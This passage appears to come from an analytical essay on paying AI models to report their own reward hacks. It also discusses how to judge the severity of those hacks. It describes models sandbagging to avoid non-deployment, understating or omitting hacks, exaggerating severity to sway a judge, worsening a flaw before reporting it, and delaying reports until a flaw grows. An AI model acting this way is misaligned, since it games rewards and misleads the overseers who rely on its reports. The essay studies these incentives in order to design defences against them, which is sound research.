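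The argument is weaker for severity. A judge can confirm a single cheat once the model points to it, but a claim like "this would work on most tasks" covers hundreds of cases the judge hasn't seen. The model also has a reason to omit subtle hacks. Suppose the judge would notice a missing hack 1% of the time, but misunderstand an honest description of it and mark it down 5% of the time. If the penalty were the same in both cases, the model would earn more by omitting the hack and confessing to something small.

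Barak and colleagues found something close to an understated confession in a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They told the model that its developer wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Confession training made admissions clearer in most of their tests but seemed to make them worse in this one. In most of the failures, the model truthfully admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit, the fact that would have made the behaviour serious. The researchers call these cases borderline.

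Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% chance that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so if the model misbehaved in half of them, it failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes nearly all of these misses to genuine confusion and describes the work as a small proof of concept.

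A judge needs details to set a severity tier, but details are harder to obtain than admissions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to report on themselves and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The questioning scored 0.98 out of 1 at detecting the objectives, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0 for models without the training. But it recovered between 28% and 100% of the details.

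### What makes a reward hack severe

CVSS scores a flaw by the attacker's access and the damage to data, and neither measure fits a model that games its own test. The severity of a reward hack depends on how often it works, how much it raises the score, how hard it is to notice and whether the habit spreads to other tasks. Spread matters because, as OpenAI notes, shortcuts learned in training can sometimes lead to worse behaviour once a model is in use.

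These measures can conflict. Suppose one hack works on 60% of tasks and adds 0.05 to a score out of 1, while another works on 2% of tasks and adds a full point. Their average gains are 0.03 and 0.02, so the common hack looks slightly worse. But if the developer's monitors always catch the common hack and never the rare one, the developer would probably rather know about the rare one.

The word-count hack is also hard to rate because its severity depends on what the model learned. If it learned only this trick, the hack might deserve a low tier, since anyone who counts the words can expose it and it helps only when the judge can't count. It would be much more serious if the model had learned a general habit of attaching false labels to its work whenever a judge won't check them. A few bad letters aren't enough to tell which it learned.

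A judge can read the code containing a software flaw and work out who could exploit it, but much of a reward hack's severity depends on the model's behaviour across tasks that nobody has examined. An AI reporter that found the hack after many attempts may have a count of the failures, while the judge sees only the attempt in the report. A model describing its own conduct also has access to the internal activity that produced it, which Barak and colleagues suggest may help it explain what it did. This information would also help a reporter exaggerate.

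### Paying for what a rerun shows

A developer can rely less on the reporter's claims by measuring part of the severity itself. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and an AI reports a hack that it says works on most of them. The judge picks 100 tasks at random, follows the reported steps on each and finds that the hack works on 12. If the payment is $10,000 multiplied by the measured share, the AI earns $1,200. It would have earned the same if it had claimed 12% or made no claim about the share.

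A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. One standard formula for a 95% interval, where *s* is the measured share and *n* the number of tasks in the sample, is

[s + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

With s = 0.12 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%, or from 70 to 200 of the 1,000 tasks. The original claim is far outside that range. If the hack worked on half the tasks, the chance of 12 or fewer successes would be less than one in a trillion.

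Paying for the measured 12% is fair on average, because sampling errors above and below the true share cancel out in the long run. A cautious developer could pay for the bottom of the interval instead, but that would cut the award to about $700 even if the report was accurate. Testing 400 tasks and finding 48 successes would narrow the interval to roughly 9–16% and raise that lower payment to about $920. The developer should also fix the number of reruns in advance. If the reporter could ask for a second sample of 100 and keep the better result, the average payment would rise from $1,200 to about $1,380 even though the hack was the same.

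The judge also has to check, perhaps with hidden tests or a human reader, that the task was still not done each time the score rose. This could easily cost more than the award. After these checks, though, the judge can use the same rerun to measure the gain in score. If the 12 successes raise the score by an average of 0.7 and the other attempts change nothing, the hack adds an average of 0.084 per task across the 100 tasks in the sample, and the developer can base the award on that figure instead.

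The rerun shows how often the hack works when someone tries it, but not how often a model would try it unprompted. The developer can search ordinary runs for unprompted attempts, but ruling out rare behaviour takes many runs. Even if 300 runs contain no attempts, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

It is even harder to measure how difficult a hack is to notice. If the developer's monitor misses 3 of the 12 successful hacks, its true miss rate could be from about 9% to 53%, and a later monitor might do much better or worse. To measure whether the habit spreads to unrelated tasks, the developer would have to train some copies of a model with the hack available and others without it, then compare them on those tasks. A judge who pays for these qualities must still rely partly on opinion. If the developer pays only for what the rerun measures, reporters will look for common hacks and neglect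 rare ones that are harder to spot.

Payment by rerun also limits splitting. Three reports that each cover a separate 4% of tasks earn $1,200 in total, the same as one report covering 12%. But adding a base payment for each report would reward splitting again. With a $500 base, the single report would earn $1,700 and the three reports would earn $2,700 in total.

The developer can prevent this by grouping reports that the same repair fixes. Human bounties use a similar root-cause test, which the developer can run as an experiment. It fixes the faulty scoring script, reruns all three hacks and makes a single base payment if none of them still works. If two hacks need separate repairs, each earns a base payment, but the developer should still count each affected task only once. For example, if two hacks each work on 12% of tasks and both work on the same 8%, together they affect 16%.

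### Asking the reporter for a probability

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to make the reporter state the probability that its finding is high severity, then deduct more points the further that probability is from the judge's ruling. Suppose a high-severity finding earns 10 points and a medium one earns 3. The ruling counts as 1 for high and 0 for medium, and the reporter loses 5 times the squared difference between its stated probability and the ruling.

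If the judge rules high with probability *r* and the reporter states *s*, the average penalty is

5 × [(s − r)² + r(1 − r)]

The second term doesn't depend on the statement, so the reporter minimises the penalty by stating r exactly. Suppose a finding has a true 0.2 chance of being high and the judge always recognises the right tier. Stating 0.2 brings an average penalty of 0.80 points, while stating 0.9 brings one of 3.25 and earns the reporter nothing extra.

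The result changes if a bold statement influences the judge. In the last row below, such a statement persuades the judge to rule high 60% of the time.

| Stated probability | Judge rules high | Average tier pay | Average penalty | Net pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4.40 | 0.80 | 3.60 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 4.40 | 3.25 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 7.20 | 1.65 | 5.55 |

Persuading the judge adds 2.80 points of tier pay but only 0.85 points of penalty, so exaggeration is profitable again. The penalty compares the statement with the judge's ruling, which the statement helped to produce. In this example, stating 0.9 becomes profitable once it raises the chance of a high ruling above about 42%.

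A small exaggeration can benefit the reporter even if it sways the judge much less. Stating 0.3 instead of 0.2 adds only 0.05 points to the penalty if the judge isn't swayed, because squaring keeps the penalty for small errors low. The reporter gains if the higher number raises the chance of a high ruling from 20% to just over 21%.

A heavier penalty is only a partial remedy. In the 60% case, multiplying the squared error by 17 instead of 5 would make the bold statement unprofitable. But if confident reports always persuaded the judge, a reporter could state 1.0 and incur no penalty, while an honest reporter who stated 0.2 would still be penalized for the uncertainty. Increasing the multiplier would then widen the exaggerator's lead. The rule works only if the judge hasn't seen the stated probability or any other attempt to persuade.

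### Making the flaw worse, or waiting

Even a perfect judge can't stop a reporter from making a flaw worse before reporting it. Under the scoring rule, a reporter who raises the true chance of a high rating from 0.2 to 0.8, and reports it honestly, increases its average net pay from 3.60 to 7.80. An AI that writes test scripts or training tasks might be able to do this by copying a faulty line into more of them. The rerun would then measure the larger flaw accurately, and the AI would be paid for it.

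Human reporters can also induce misbehaviour on demand. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a five-week contest in which people submitted examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The organisers received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. Their write-up marks in red any wording in the winning prompts that nudged the agent. An agent that misbehaves after a nudge may still have a real fault, but the example gives little idea of how often it would misbehave without the nudge.

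A judge of reward hacks can test whether suggestive wording caused a hack by removing the wording and running the task again. If an AI reporter can edit the test itself, the developer can measure the hack on a copy saved before the reporter had access, and pay nothing for flaws the reporter introduced. Paying nothing would be unfair to a model that introduced a flaw by accident and reported it promptly, so the developer might still pay a small sum for the disclosure.

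A reporter can profit as much from waiting as from tampering. Suppose a hack works on 12% of tasks now and will work on 40% once the developer reuses the faulty script. A reporter paid in proportion to the measured share of affected tasks can earn $4,000 instead of $1,200 by staying silent until then. The developer could reduce the award rate for each week of delay, but the reduction has to offset the flaw's growth. If the affected share grows by 10% a week and the rate falls by 5%, waiting still raises the payment by 4.5% a week. The rate would have to fall by more than about 9% a week to make waiting unprofitable.

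A developer has one advantage over a human bounty programme, because it can log what its models do. If the logs show that a model first used the hack on 3 March, the developer can base the payment on the share of tasks affected on that date, however late the report arrives. The logs can't show when a model noticed a flaw it never used.

### Flat payments, blind judges and random audits

The remaining options reduce or remove the reporter's influence over the tier. Each of them can discourage some useful reports.

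| Scheme | Missed reports | Delayed reports | Understated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment for every valid hack | Severe hacks that take longer to find | Few, because a larger flaw earns no more | Likely, because describing the full harm earns nothing |
| Judge sees only the evidence | Hacks that need explaining | Reporters wait until they have stronger evidence | Judge underrates subtle hacks |
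| Random audits with fines | Doubtful findings | Payment waits for the audit | Reporters claim a lower tier to avoid a fine |

**Flat payments** remove the reward for claiming a higher severity tier, but they give the reporter no reason to look for worse hacks. Suppose every valid hack earns 5 points, and a trivial one takes an hour to find while a severe one takes four. Searching for trivial hacks then earns four times as many points per hour. Reporters also still have a reason to exaggerate borderline findings, because passing off a harmless quirk as a reward hack earns all 5 points.

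A flat payment may also be too small to make a model give up a hack it is using. A model that values reward and expects the hack to earn it 8 more points won't disclose it for 5. But Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that an AI that dislikes risk might cooperate for about 10 cents a day. If so, a flat payment could be enough to get such an AI to report the hacks it already knows about, though it still wouldn't give the AI a reason to look for severe hacks in particular.

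**Blind judging** hides the claimed tier and the reporter's argument from the judge, who sees only the steps, the logs and the results of the rerun. The judge may therefore underrate hacks whose evidence looks harmless without an explanation. In the sandbagging test, for example, wrong answers alone would look like ordinary mistakes. If a blind judge recognised only 70% of high findings and rated the rest medium, the average award for a high finding would fall from 10 points to 7.9. The reporter can still choose which logs to submit, so the judge should collect its own where possible.

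A less severe version would have a second model rewrite the report to separate what the reporter demonstrated from what it only claimed, as Feng and colleagues did with bounty reports. The judge would still see the explanation, but without most of the salesmanship. The second model could remove a true warning or keep an inflated one, so the developer would have to measure how often it made each mistake.

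**Random audits** let a developer pay most reports at the claimed tier and investigate a few thoroughly. Suppose a high-severity report pays 10 points and a medium one pays 3. The developer audits 10% of reports, and an audited overclaim earns the correct 3 points minus a fine. The fine has to be 63 points to cancel the average gain from claiming high for a flaw the reporter knows is medium. If the developer audited half of the reports, a 7-point fine would be enough.

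If the fine is just large enough to deter a known lie, a reporter with any real doubt about the tier still gains on average by claiming the high one. If 10% of reports are audited, the fine would have to be 133 points for the reporter to claim high only when high was more likely than not. One honest mistake could then cancel the pay for 44 medium findings. A risk-averse reporter would probably understate doubtful findings or not report them.

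The auditor must also be harder to persuade than the ordinary judge, or the audit will repeat the judge's error. Redwood's plan to settle most payments later, with better tools for examining a model's motives, amounts to a very delayed audit. It could catch exaggerations that no current judge would notice. But it would give little incentive to a model that strongly preferred to spend its reward soon, and the result would come too late to correct a training run already under way.

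A developer could combine several of these schemes by paying 3 points for any hack that a rerun reproduces, plus a bonus of up to 7 points in proportion to the share of tasks affected. The hack that worked on 12% of tasks would earn 3.84 points. A rare hack that no monitor catches would earn little more than 3 points, however dangerous it was. The developer should therefore include low-paid reports in its random audits and pay extra for any that turn out to be severe.
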